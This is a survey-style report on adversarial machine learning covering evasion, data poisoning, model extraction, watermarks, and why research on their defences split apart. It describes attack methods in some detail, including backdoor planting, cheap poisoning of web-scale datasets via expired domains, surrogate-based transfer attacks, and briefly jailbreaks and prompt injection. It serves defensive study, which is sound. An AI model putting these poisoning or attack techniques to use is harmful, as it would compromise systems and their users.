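# Separate defences against adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft: why they developed apart and what that costs

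## The three threats and the standard defences

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them. This report covers three of these threats. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gets it wrong; researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Model theft means obtaining a model without permission, either by copying its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or by training a copy on the model's answers. Each threat has its own defences and measures of success. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) argue that a deployed model faces several of these threats at once, and that defences that work separately can interfere with one another when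 combined.

Suppose a company sells road-sign recognition. It trains an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into classes such as "stop" and "speed limit", both on its own labelled photographs and on images it downloads from the public web. Customers upload photographs, pay per query, and get back the most likely class with a probability for every class. An attacker can attempt evasion through the uploaded photographs, or poisoning through the downloaded images long before the service has customers. A competitor can attempt extraction, which is theft by copying answers, by training on the service's replies as labelled examples. An intruder who breaks into a server, or a bribed employee, can instead copy the weights directly.

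The same notation describes all three threats. The network is $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $x$ is an image whose correct class is $y$. The loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ by gradient descent until the average loss over the training set $D$ is small.

### Evasion and adversarial training

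An attacker who wants the service to misread a stop sign looks for a small change to the photograph that makes the loss as large as possible. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of machine learning risks and defences, write the problem as

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, $\|\delta\|$ measures its size, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use. Under the most common measure, $\epsilon$ limits how much any single pixel can change, and every pixel can change by that much at once. Researchers keep $\epsilon$ small so that a person wouldn't notice the change. They use this limit mainly because it is convenient to measure, and real attackers need not obey it. For example, someone who puts a sticker on a real sign exceeds the limit and can still fool the network.

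The search holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it. The quickest version takes one step, adding $\epsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x \ell)$, which changes each pixel by the full allowance in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent, the stronger standard attack, takes many smaller steps and after each one brings the image back within the permitted range. An attacker with the weights can compute these gradients exactly, but a customer of the road-sign service has to estimate them from the replies, or compute them on a substitute network and hope that the resulting image also fools the service's model.

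Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack described above, the outer minimum is training, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. This method is called adversarial training. In practice, the company would take each batch of photographs, alter them by running projected gradient descent against the current network, and then update the weights on the altered photographs with their correct labels. Running the attack on every batch makes training take several times as much computation.

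Adversarial training works only if the inner search finds something close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that a network which resists this attack resists any attack that relies on gradients alone, but conceded that isolated worse cases might exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks correctly classified more than 89% of altered handwritten digits (MNIST) but only 46% of altered small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

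Those percentages are robust accuracy, the standard score:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i) = y_i\big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attack only ever finds some harmful $\delta_i$, perhaps not the most harmful, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper limit that a better attack can lower. Certified methods avoid the problem by proving a bound for every change within the budget. Either way the score means little without ordinary accuracy beside it, because adversarial training usually costs some correct answers on untouched images.

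### Poisoning, data cleaning and model repair

A poisoner never touches the customer's photograph, or need not. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, sort poisoning by its aim. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse across the board. Targeted poisoning makes it fail on particular inputs that the attacker has picked out beforehand. Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. They express the indiscriminate case as two problems, one inside the other:

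$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ L(V, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta \ \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta}, \theta).$$

In the first part, the attacker picks alterations $\delta$ from the feasible set $\Delta$ so that the trained model has a high loss on clean test images $V$. In the second part, the company trains as usual, finding the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ over its clean data $D$ and the poisoned samples $D_p^{\delta}$. For a backdoor, the attacker instead picks $\delta$ to minimise $L(V,\theta^*) + L(V_t,\theta^*)$, where $V_t$ holds images that carry the trigger and the label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean images.

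Solving this exactly is impractical for a large network because the usual gradient method takes time that grows with the cube of the number of weights. Attackers therefore take shortcuts, and the oldest is simple. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a pattern onto some training images, gave those images a false label and trained as usual. Their detector for American street signs learned to misread a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it, but lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. A buyer who tested the model on ordinary photographs would see nothing wrong, which is the purpose of the second term above. In their scenario, a dishonest contractor ran the whole training process, but later attacks needed control of only a share of the data. Some of these keep every label correct and alter the images so slightly that a human checker would pass them.

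An outsider could get pictures into the road-sign company's training set if the company uses one of the many large image collections that are only lists of web addresses with captions. Whoever trains on such a collection downloads the pictures afresh. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that many domains on these lists had expired, so anyone could buy one and serve different pictures from the same addresses. For $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, some 40,000 images, or the same share of COYO-700M, another public collection. Published attacks often need no more than 0.01%. However, Carlini and colleagues note that the attack behind that figure also changed the captions, which the buyer of a domain cannot do. As a defence, they propose publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short code that no longer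 matches once the file changes. This also rejects harmless changes, such as a website resizing its images, and doesn't catch pictures that were already bad when the list was made.

Cinà and colleagues count six families of defence against poisoning that gets through. Two are applied before or during training. Data sanitisation removes suspect samples, on the reasoning that a poisoned sample must differ from the rest in some way to have any effect. When the difference is invisible in an image's pixels, it often shows up in the network's internal representation of the image. Robust training changes the learning procedure. One version splits the data into many small subsets, trains a classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote, so an attacker has to corrupt a majority of the classifiers.

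The other four start from a finished model. Inspection checks whether the model contains a backdoor. Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the trigger pattern. One such method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small patch that makes the model put a whole batch of images in the same class, on the theory that a patch that does this reliably must resemble a trigger. Model sanitisation then repairs the network by pruning neurons or training it further on clean data. A filter at the point of use can catch or clean images that seem to carry a trigger. The road-sign company holds the data, the training code and the weights, so it could try any of these. A firm that only rents access to somebody else's model can use just the filter.

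Defenders score such methods on attack success rate, which for a backdoor is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class, and on accuracy on clean images. A useful repair lowers the first without ruining the second. In 2022, most defences against poisoning had been tested on backdoors triggered by a patch, such as a sticker. When Cinà and colleagues matched defences to the attacks that their inventors had tested them on, they found around fifty for patch triggers, eleven for triggers that look natural in the scene, such as sunglasses on a face, and none for optimised indiscriminate poisoning with correct labels.

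### Differentially private training

This defence comes from privacy research. Its original purpose is to stop membership inference, in which an outsider works out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training data. The definition compares two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record. A training procedure $A$ is $(\epsilon_{dp}, \delta_{dp})$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $Q$ of possible models,

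$$\Pr[A(D) \in Q] \ \le\ e^{\epsilon_{dp}} \Pr[A(D') \in Q] + \delta_{dp}.$$

The privacy and evasion literatures use $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ for unrelated quantities, so the subscript $dp$ marks the privacy versions. The privacy budget $\epsilon_{dp}$ limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, and $\delta_{dp}$ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Szyller and Asokan trained with $\epsilon_{dp} = 3$ and, on CIFAR-10, $\delta_{dp} = 10^{-5}$. This guarantee is weaker than the word "private" suggests, because $e^3$ is about 20, so adding or removing one photograph could make a given outcome up to about twenty times more likely.

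The usual way to meet the definition is the algorithm from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), which changes ordinary gradient descent in two places:

$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|_2 / C)}, \qquad \tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big).$$

Each record $i$ in a group of $L$ produces a gradient $g_i$, a direction in which to move the weights. The first formula shortens any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$. The second adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise whose spread is $\sigma$ times $C$, and divides by the group size. Every step loses some privacy, and an accounting method tracks the total loss, $\epsilon_{dp}$.

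A poisoned image is one more record, so clipping also limits its influence on training, which is why Cinà and colleagues list differential privacy among the robust training methods. However, the formal guarantee covers only one record. Chaining the inequality across a hundred poisoned images gives a factor of $e^{100\epsilon_{dp}}$, which is too large to rule anything out, so only experiments can show whether differential privacy protects against larger batches of poison.

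The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the noise often degrades performance significantly and that the method can amplify existing biases. It also reports that results depend heavily on the clipping threshold, noise level, learning rate and batch size. Because the privacy protection reduces accuracy, a fair score includes test accuracy as well as $\epsilon_{dp}$ and $\delta_{dp}$.

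### Extraction and limits on the answers

The extractor pays for queries like anyone else. With a set $X$ of images and the service's replies to them, the attacker fits a surrogate model $\hat f_\phi$ with weights $\phi$:

$$\min_\phi \ \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x_i \in X} \ell\big(\hat f_\phi(x_i),\, f_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

The attacker trains a model in the ordinary way, but with the victim's answers in place of the true labels. The images need not show road signs. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, examined 47 papers on stealing image classifiers. Some attackers had pictures from the same source as the victim's training data, some had pictures of the same kind of thing, and others used unrelated or purely synthetic pictures. The victim's reply could be a label alone, a full list of probabilities, or an explanation highlighting the regions of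 the image that mattered most.

Three measures of success are common. Accuracy is the surrogate's share of correct answers. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which surrogate and victim agree:

$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f_\phi(x_i) = f_\theta(x_i)\big).$$

If the company's network misreads 5% of signs, a perfect copy misreads the same 5% and scores 100% on fidelity but 95% on accuracy. A competitor who wants a good product cares about accuracy, while someone studying the victim's mistakes cares about fidelity. The third measure, transferability, is the share of adversarial examples made against the surrogate that also fool the victim. The number of queries, $|X|$, measures the effort the attack takes.

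Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, found that the most common defences against model theft are output perturbation and monitoring. Output perturbation distorts replies so that each is less useful for training a surrogate model. Providers also monitor for customers whose queries look like attempts to collect training data. A service can also cap queries or return labels without probabilities, though many attacks need only labels. These defences slow theft, but Szyller and Asokan say they cannot prevent it. It is hard to see how they could, since a reply that helps an honest customer is also a usable training example. It makes sense to judge a defence by the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity at a fixed number of queries, weighed against what honest customers lose.

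### Watermarks and fingerprints

Owners who cannot stop a theft may still want to prove it, and for this they can add a watermark, which is a hidden behaviour or data pattern. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, collected 100 abstract images, assigned each a random class, and mixed two of them into every training batch. On CIFAR-10, the watermarked network gave the assigned class for all 100 images, while an unmarked one did so for 7%. Accuracy on ordinary test images was almost the same, at 93.8% with the watermark and 93.4% without. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the 100 images and counts how many it labels with the assigned class.

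How many matches make a case? An innocent model with $m$ classes should hit each random label with probability $1/m$. The chance that it makes no more than $k$ errors on $n$ trigger images is then

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\Big(\frac{m-1}{m}\Big)^{i}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\Big)^{n-i}.$$

With ten classes and 100 images, even 50 matches would occur by chance less than once in $10^{23}$ tries. So a watermark that loses half its matches is still strong evidence, provided the random-guessing assumption holds.

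The abstract images and their false labels are a backdoor, as Adi and colleagues acknowledge. They define a backdoor as a set of inputs on which the model reliably gives a chosen wrong answer while staying accurate elsewhere, and they prove that anyone who can plant a sufficiently durable one can build a watermark from it. They also note that training the mark in from the start is related to data poisoning. The company's secret images and the attacker's sticky note both rely on the network memorising examples that contradict the rest of its training. They differ in who planted them and why. A procedure that removes backdoors therefore has no technical basis for sparing the owner's, and training that limits the influence of any single record works against both.

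Many watermarks are of this kind, but not all. Radioactive data, a method for marking datasets, makes imperceptible changes to some of the training images, using a search much like the one for adversarial examples. A model trained on the marked images should have a lower loss on them than on the unmarked originals, and the size of that difference is the score. Extraction makes any mark harder to preserve, because the thief's queries may never include the trigger images and the surrogate may never learn them. Some schemes therefore force a mark into the surrogate, or tie it to the main task so that the surrogate learns both.

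Fingerprinting tests for theft using properties the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to change the model. In dataset inference, the owner measures how far images lie from the boundaries between classes, and trains a small classifier to use those distances to tell the owner's private training images from unseen ones. The owner then queries the suspected model with some of the training images. If the classifier identifies them as training images to a degree that chance would rarely produce, the owner has evidence of theft. Szyller and Asokan require a p-value of at most 0.001. Other fingerprints use adversarial examples that fool the original and its copies but not independent models. False alarms matter as much as misses, and Duddu and colleagues also consider dishonest owners who claim that an independently trained model was stolen from them.

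### The same threats to language models

Large language models face close variants of all three threats. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page or an email. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) groups jailbreaks with prompt injection and lists both separately from evasion. The attacker can write anything, so the budget $\epsilon$ has no obvious equivalent. Attackers can also poison a language model at more points than they can the road-sign classifier. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists pretraining on bulk text, fine-tuning on narrower data, and preference alignment, in which developers adjust a model to fit judgements about its answers. Extraction is usually called unauthorised distillation, in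 which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's text without the consent of the stronger model's owner.

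## What treating threats in isolation means, and why the work divided

Each defence in the road-sign example has its own attacker and its own score. Szyller and Asokan observe that the field also largely works on one type of threat at a time. Critics say this treats threats in isolation. That phrase can refer to a threat model, an evaluation or an organisation, and evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

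A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. An isolated threat model gives the attacker a single goal. The road-sign company might plan for a vandal who wants a stop sign misread, and separately for a competitor who wants a copy of the network. It would then miss an attacker who first copies the network and uses the copy to work out which changes to a photograph will fool the original.

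In an isolated evaluation, the defender tests a defence only against the attack it is meant to stop. For example, the defender might measure the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network but never check whether its watermark survived the training. The defender makes a narrower version of the same mistake by trying only one method of attack, for example by testing a backdoor detector only on sticker triggers.

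Treating threats in isolation means giving different threats to different people. Companies assign them to separate teams, and research on each threat has its own conferences, funding programmes and benchmarks.

Any of the three kinds of isolation can occur without the others. Backdoor specialists can run their repair method on a watermarked model and check how it affects the watermark. A single security team responsible for every threat can still test each defence alone. So separate conferences don't prove that anyone's tests were too narrow, and researchers can test more widely without merging the conferences.

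### The early framework

The field started out undivided. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) put attacks on training and attacks on a finished system into one framework. Its running example was a network intrusion detector, a program that learns to tell normal traffic from break-ins. It described each attack by three properties. The first was influence. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack probes or analyses the finished detector. The second was how specific the target was, from one particular break-in to any break-in. The third was the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets a break-in accepted as normal traffic, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the detector becomes useless.

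A second table matched defences to the same attacks. Barreno and colleagues suggested regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, to counter causative attacks, and hiding information from the attacker to counter exploratory ones. Randomising the detector's decision boundary would make targeted attacks harder but would cause more errors in ordinary use. They called this part of the paper speculative and left the testing to others.

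The 2006 framework joined evasion and poisoning, but treated model extraction as a step towards evasion. Barreno and colleagues described an attacker who maps the decision boundary by sending queries, which is close to extraction, but that attacker's purpose was to find a break-in that would go undetected. Neither integrity nor availability covers the loss to an owner whose model someone copies.

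*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of work, describes a small community that met across disciplines in this period. A 2007 workshop at NIPS, a machine learning conference, brought together researchers from machine learning and computer security. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to an image could fool the best neural networks of the time. Research expanded quickly, mostly in computer vision, and several later surveys date the whole field from that year, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* calls a misconception. That misconception may also have encouraged the division, because someone who thinks the field began in 2014 starts with evasion and has no reason to look up a framework from 2006.

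### How divided the work became

In *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018) found the work "fragmented across several research communities", which they named as machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, and lacking a common vocabulary. This is evidence that the communities worked in isolation, but they were divided by discipline. A machine learning group could publish on both evasion and poisoning, so the finding doesn't show that researchers divided the work by threat.

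Three American funding programmes come closer to showing that. Their calls for proposals came out between December 2018 and May 2019. The first was SAILS, from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to *IARPA posts new BAA for SAILS program* in Intelligence Community News, IARPA named adversarial examples, training-time attacks and attacks on privacy as dangers to machine learning, but asked only for defences against attacks on privacy, such as membership inference.

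IARPA ran TrojAI and SAILS as separate programmes, although it scheduled the bidders' briefing for both on a single day in February 2019. In the *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the US Army Research Office, IARPA's partner, asked for software that examines a finished neural network and gives the probability that it contains a Trojan (a backdoor). The call excluded inspection of the training data.

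The third programme, GARD, was broader. In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for defences against both poisoning and attacks on a model in use. It planned to test them in later phases against backdoors and against several attacks combined. But each team could work on just one of the two threats. DARPA also excluded data theft and privacy because GARD concerned attacks that make a model behave incorrectly. Model extraction falls outside GARD for the same reason, since it doesn't change the victim model's answers. Going by their announcements, none of the three programmes asked for defences against model theft. This is good evidence that funders divided the work by threat, with GARD as a partial exception.

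In the GARD call, DARPA also complained that existing defences tended to be "highly specific" and worked only against particular attacks. Its example was adversarial training, which protects against changes under the size limit used in training but can fail against changes of another kind. Similarly, Cinà and colleagues found that patch triggers dominated the tests of poisoning defences. Both findings concern the narrower fault, in which researchers test too few methods of attack within one threat.

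Software is less divided than funding. DARPA (2021) said GARD's test platform was built on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free code library with tools for evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks. Anyone with the library can run all four types of attack on one model, so a lack of tools only partly explains why researchers evaluate threats in isolation.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether researchers test defences together. It searched the literature for work combining each of the 28 possible pairs of eight defence types, and found none for 14 pairs. In the table below, each pair appears twice, once under each partner.

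| Type of defence | Studied together with | No study found with |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion robustness | All seven others | None |
| Differential privacy | All seven others | None |
| Poisoning defences | Evasion robustness, differential privacy, group fairness | Model watermarks, data watermarks, fingerprints, explanations |
| Model watermarks | Evasion robustness, differential privacy | Poisoning defences, data watermarks, fingerprints, group fairness, explanations |
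| Data watermarks | Evasion robustness, differential privacy | Poisoning defences, model watermarks, fingerprints, group fairness, explanations |
| Fingerprints | Evasion robustness, differential privacy | Poisoning defences, model watermarks, data watermarks, group fairness, explanations |
| Group fairness | Evasion robustness, differential privacy, poisoning defences | Model watermarks, data watermarks, fingerprints, explanations |
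| Explanations | Evasion robustness, differential privacy | Poisoning defences, model watermarks, data watermarks, fingerprints, group fairness |

Group fairness here means training a model to treat demographic groups alike, and explanations are methods that show which parts of an input affected the answer. Every studied pair includes evasion robustness or differential privacy, except the pairing of poisoning defences with group fairness.

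The most important gap for the three threats is between poisoning defences and ownership checks (model watermarks, data watermarks and fingerprints). Duddu, Zhang and Asokan found no work that pairs poisoning defences with any of these checks, even though many watermarks are themselves backdoors and many poisoning defences exist to remove backdoors. The six studied pairs that involve an ownership check also have little research behind them. Szyller and Asokan's paper appears in all six and is the only source for four.

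A blank in the table means that Duddu, Zhang and Asokan's search found no work on that pair of defences, not that nobody has studied it. They searched with phrases such as "combining" followed by the names of two defences, then followed citations. This could miss relevant work that doesn't describe itself as combining defences, such as work on how thieves remove watermarks. A blank also doesn't mean that two defences conflict. They later tested many of the missing combinations themselves as part of their work on Def\Con, a procedure for predicting conflicts.

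### Why the work divided

The work divided partly because the attackers need different access at different times. Papernot and colleagues rank attackers on training by whether they can only read the data, add to it, change it, or alter the learning algorithm. They rank attackers on a finished model by how much they know, from query answers alone to the full architecture and weights. At the road-sign company, the natural places to stop these attackers are the data pipeline, the training code and the query service, and each requires different skills.

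TrojAI shows how a defender's access to data and models can define a research problem. In its call, the Army Research Office noted that data sets of around a billion items are impractical to clean or monitor, and that many users get their models from outside vendors or public repositories. These users have little beyond the finished network, so methods that need the training data would be no use in a programme designed for them.

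Several parties may also share the work on one model. Szyller and Asokan imagine a company that worries about evasion, buys data from a supplier that marks its data sets, and trains on a platform that adds its own watermark. Adversarial training can destroy the supplier's mark, and the platform's watermark can weaken the model's resistance to evasion. The supplier and the platform care about proving ownership, and the company cares about evasion, so no party has a reason to check all three defences. To avoid these conflicts, they would have to tell one another in advance which training methods their products can tolerate.

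Different metrics reinforce the separation. GARD's main score was

$$\frac{M-P}{N-P},$$

where $N$ is accuracy without an attack, $P$ is accuracy under attack with no defence, and $M$ is accuracy under attack with the new defence. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10% and the defence brings it back to 66%, the score is 0.7, the level that DARPA wanted teams to exceed in the second phase. TrojAI instead used the log score,

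$$-\,y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the detector's stated probability of a Trojan, and $y$ is 1 if there is one and 0 if not. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.69, and one that answers 0.9 for a clean model scores 2.3.

Nobody can convert either of these scores into the other or into the p-value in an ownership claim. A team can do well on its own score without calculating the others. The log score does not depend on who planted a backdoor, so a detector that flagged an owner's backdoor watermark would be working as intended.

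Publication incentives may also discourage wider tests. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among those cited in 16 reviews. The imbalance was larger at security venues (189 to 90) than at AI venues (332 to 297). Zhang argues that an attack paper succeeds if it shows one system failing, while reviewers expect a defence to hold up across many models and data sets, and against attackers who adapt to it. Checking whether the defence also harms other protections adds to that work.

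Researchers who propose a new defence therefore have a reason to leave such checks out, since each one could reveal a flaw. This is an inference from Zhang's argument, because the counts compare attacks with defences and don't record how many threats each paper covered. The sample also depends on which papers the reviews cited, and the most lopsided reviews each covered one class of attack. Zhang adds that companies often keep their defences private. Practice inside companies may be less divided than the published research, and surveys of practitioners are a better guide to that than counts of papers.

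### The case for specialisation

The main advantage of dividing the work is that research on one threat at a time allows steady improvement and lets practitioners judge what each new method adds. Szyller and Asokan acknowledge this, although they want defences tested together. TrojAI was designed to work this way. For its first stage, the Army Research Office planned to publish about 1,000 networks, each labelled as clean or Trojaned, so that teams could develop detectors. An independent group would then run the detectors on 100 hidden networks, with 24 hours to process them all. The organisers could attribute a higher score to a better detector because the rest of the problem would stay the same.

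The results were specific enough to be useful. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes test rounds that began with image classifiers in 2020 and reached large language models in 2024. Detectors that looked for statistical oddities in a network's weights were fast and did well on small models, but were much less effective on large ones. Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, took more computation and was arguably the most successful approach. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. These findings would have been hard to establish in an experiment that varied three threats at once. IARPA also widened the programme in 2022 to include removing backdoors, so the narrow start didn't prevent a broader scope later.

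The same report also gives some support to the other side, because Reese and colleagues conclude that security requires defences at every stage of the AI supply chain. They also describe "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit these much like a planted trigger. This looks a lot like evasion, so a programme about backdoors ended up studying a problem that evasion researchers share.

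Specialists can also point out that few systems face every threat. A company that publishes its weights has little to lose from extraction. Szyller and Asokan accept that adversarial training is unnecessary for a system with no user-facing interface. Unneeded defences can also reduce accuracy. In their experiments, differentially private training cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 38%. They had chosen a network that could support the ownership checks, and they note that other private methods lose less accuracy, but an owner without sensitive data would have no reason to accept even a smaller loss.

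The number of combinations is a further difficulty. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan list three variants of defence against evasion, three against poisoning and five for detecting unauthorised copying or use of data. These 11 defences make

$$\binom{11}{2}=55 \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{11}=2{,}048 \text{ subsets},$$

counting the empty set and each defence alone. That is before anyone varies the settings or the order in which the defences are applied. Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 models to study six pairs on three small image data sets. At that rate, 55 pairs would take over 9,000 models, and nobody could retrain a large language model that many times.

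Szyller and Asokan argue that conflicts between defences are more than an engineering problem and that researchers should check for them while developing a method. A specialist could instead argue that researchers should perfect each defence separately and leave joint testing to whoever deploys the model, since the deployer needs to test only the one subset, out of 2,048, that it plans to use. Szyller and Asokan's view is persuasive where a conflict comes from the way a defence works, because a deployer who discovers it at the end may have to drop one of the defences. It is less persuasive where changing the settings would solve the problem.

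Zhang accepts that in some younger areas, researchers must learn how systems fail before they can defend them, but argues that they have already spent years finding and classifying attacks for adversarial examples, membership inference and model extraction. By the same reasoning, joint work was hard to justify when each threat was poorly understood, but is easier to justify now.

### What the case for integration has to show

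Evidence that researchers work separately isn't enough to show that they should stop. The case for integrated defence rests on five premises, which the following sections test against experiments and incidents:

1. **Deployed models face several threats at once.** This has to be true of real systems with attackers who have something to gain. A list of attacks that are possible in principle would not establish it.
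2. **Attacks interact.** Success at one attack makes another easier or harder, as when a thief uses a copied model to prepare adversarial examples.
3. **Defences interact.** A defence against one threat changes the risk from another, or stops another defence from working. Showing this requires measurements of each defence alone and of both together.
4. **The effects are large enough to matter.** What counts as large depends on the use. Szyller and Asokan declare a conflict when robust accuracy falls by more than 10 percentage points, but allow a watermark to lose up to 30, since a damaged watermark can still prove ownership.
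5. **Joint work can find and fix these problems at acceptable cost.** If it can find a conflict but not fix it, the owner at least learns that a choice is necessary.

The argument needs the first, fourth and fifth premises, which may hold for one system and fail for another. It also needs at least one of the second and third, because either kind of interaction would be a reason for joint work. If attacks interact, defenders need threat models in which one attacker has several goals, and if defences interact, defenders need to test them together. Merging teams or funding programmes is a larger step, and it would make sense only if specialists who share their models and test results could not do the same work.

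## How one attack can strengthen or weaken another

Attacks on a model can interact in three ways: one attack can produce something that the next one needs (sequence), make another more successful (amplification) or weaken another (interference). Wang and Luan (2026) give examples of all three in their survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* and note that interactions are "not always additive". The examples come from laboratory experiments, and how much a defender should worry about each depends on what the attacker had to control there.

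### From a stolen copy to adversarial examples

A surrogate model can supply the gradients an attacker needs to fool the road-sign service. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) built surrogates using only the labels a service returned, without its training data, weights or class probabilities.

The attackers started with 100 to 150 images, had the service label them, and trained a small surrogate network on the labels. They then shifted each image slightly in a direction to which the surrogate's output was sensitive, and had the service label the shifted images too. This concentrated the queries near the boundaries between classes, where the labels change. After six rounds, they used the one-step gradient method to make adversarial examples against the surrogate and sent them to the service.

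The researchers' first target was a handwritten-digit classifier they had trained through MetaMind, a model-hosting company. It classified about 95% of ordinary digits correctly but misread 84% of the adversarial examples. The surrogate, their copy of the classifier, was only 81% accurate. Another surrogate, which started from digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67%, yet 79% of its adversarial examples fooled the service. A thief who wanted a competing product would reject both copies, but they were good enough for evasion. A company that judges its anti-theft measures by the surrogate's accuracy could therefore miss the risk of evasion.

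The team also attacked a classifier for 43 types of German traffic sign, and between 64% and 69% of the adversarial examples transferred. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 limit now usual for small colour photographs. In one test on digits, halving the limit from 0.5 to 0.25 cut the transfer rate from 85% to 22%.

Why should an image made to fool one network fool another? Let $s_i$ and $v_i$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the victim's loss with respect to pixel $i$. The one-step attack on the surrogate changes each pixel by $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(s_i)$, so for small changes the victim's loss rises by about

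$$\epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sgn}(s_i)\, v_i .$$

If the signs of $s_i$ and $v_i$ agreed on every pixel, the attack would work as well as one computed on the victim itself. If they agree on pixels that carry a share $p$ of the victim's total gradient, the attack achieves a fraction $2p-1$ of that full effect, so even 60% agreement gives a fifth of it. Papernot and colleagues found that the two sets of gradients were correlated, and they attribute this to the models' similar decision boundaries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends the result to very different kinds of model, including decision trees.

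A limit on queries, which a company might adopt to prevent theft, also affects evasion. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to attack digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's classifier then misread 96% of the adversarial examples, and Google's misread 89%. With 2,000 queries and a more efficient way of choosing them, Google's error rate rose to 98%. A cap low enough to hinder these attacks would be too low for many honest customers, and an attacker could split the queries among several accounts. An attacker with labelled pictures may not need the service's answers, because adversarial examples also transfer between models trained on different data. Public collections of labelled road signs exist, so a cap would mainly hinder attackers who had no such data.

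The surrogate also showed that testing a classifier only with direct attacks can make it look much safer than it is. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a digit classifier against changes of up to 0.15 and attacked it with changes of 0.3. Attacks computed on the classifier itself succeeded 10% of the time, while those computed on a surrogate succeeded 39% of the time. The training had flattened the classifier's gradients near the training images without removing the errors further out, and the surrogate's gradients still pointed towards those errors. The team used a one-step attack, and a stronger direct attack might have closed the gap. When they trained against changes of 0.3, both attacks succeeded about 1% of the time.

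### Poisoned data and private records

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that poisoning can make membership inference much easier. The attacker has a particular image and wants to find out whether someone else's training data contains it. Normally the attacker compares the model's confidence on the image with that of other models, some trained on the image and some not. For a typical image, confidence differs very little between these two groups. For one picture of a ship, models not trained on it gave the correct class a probability between 99.98% and 100%, and models trained on it gave between 99.99% and 100%.

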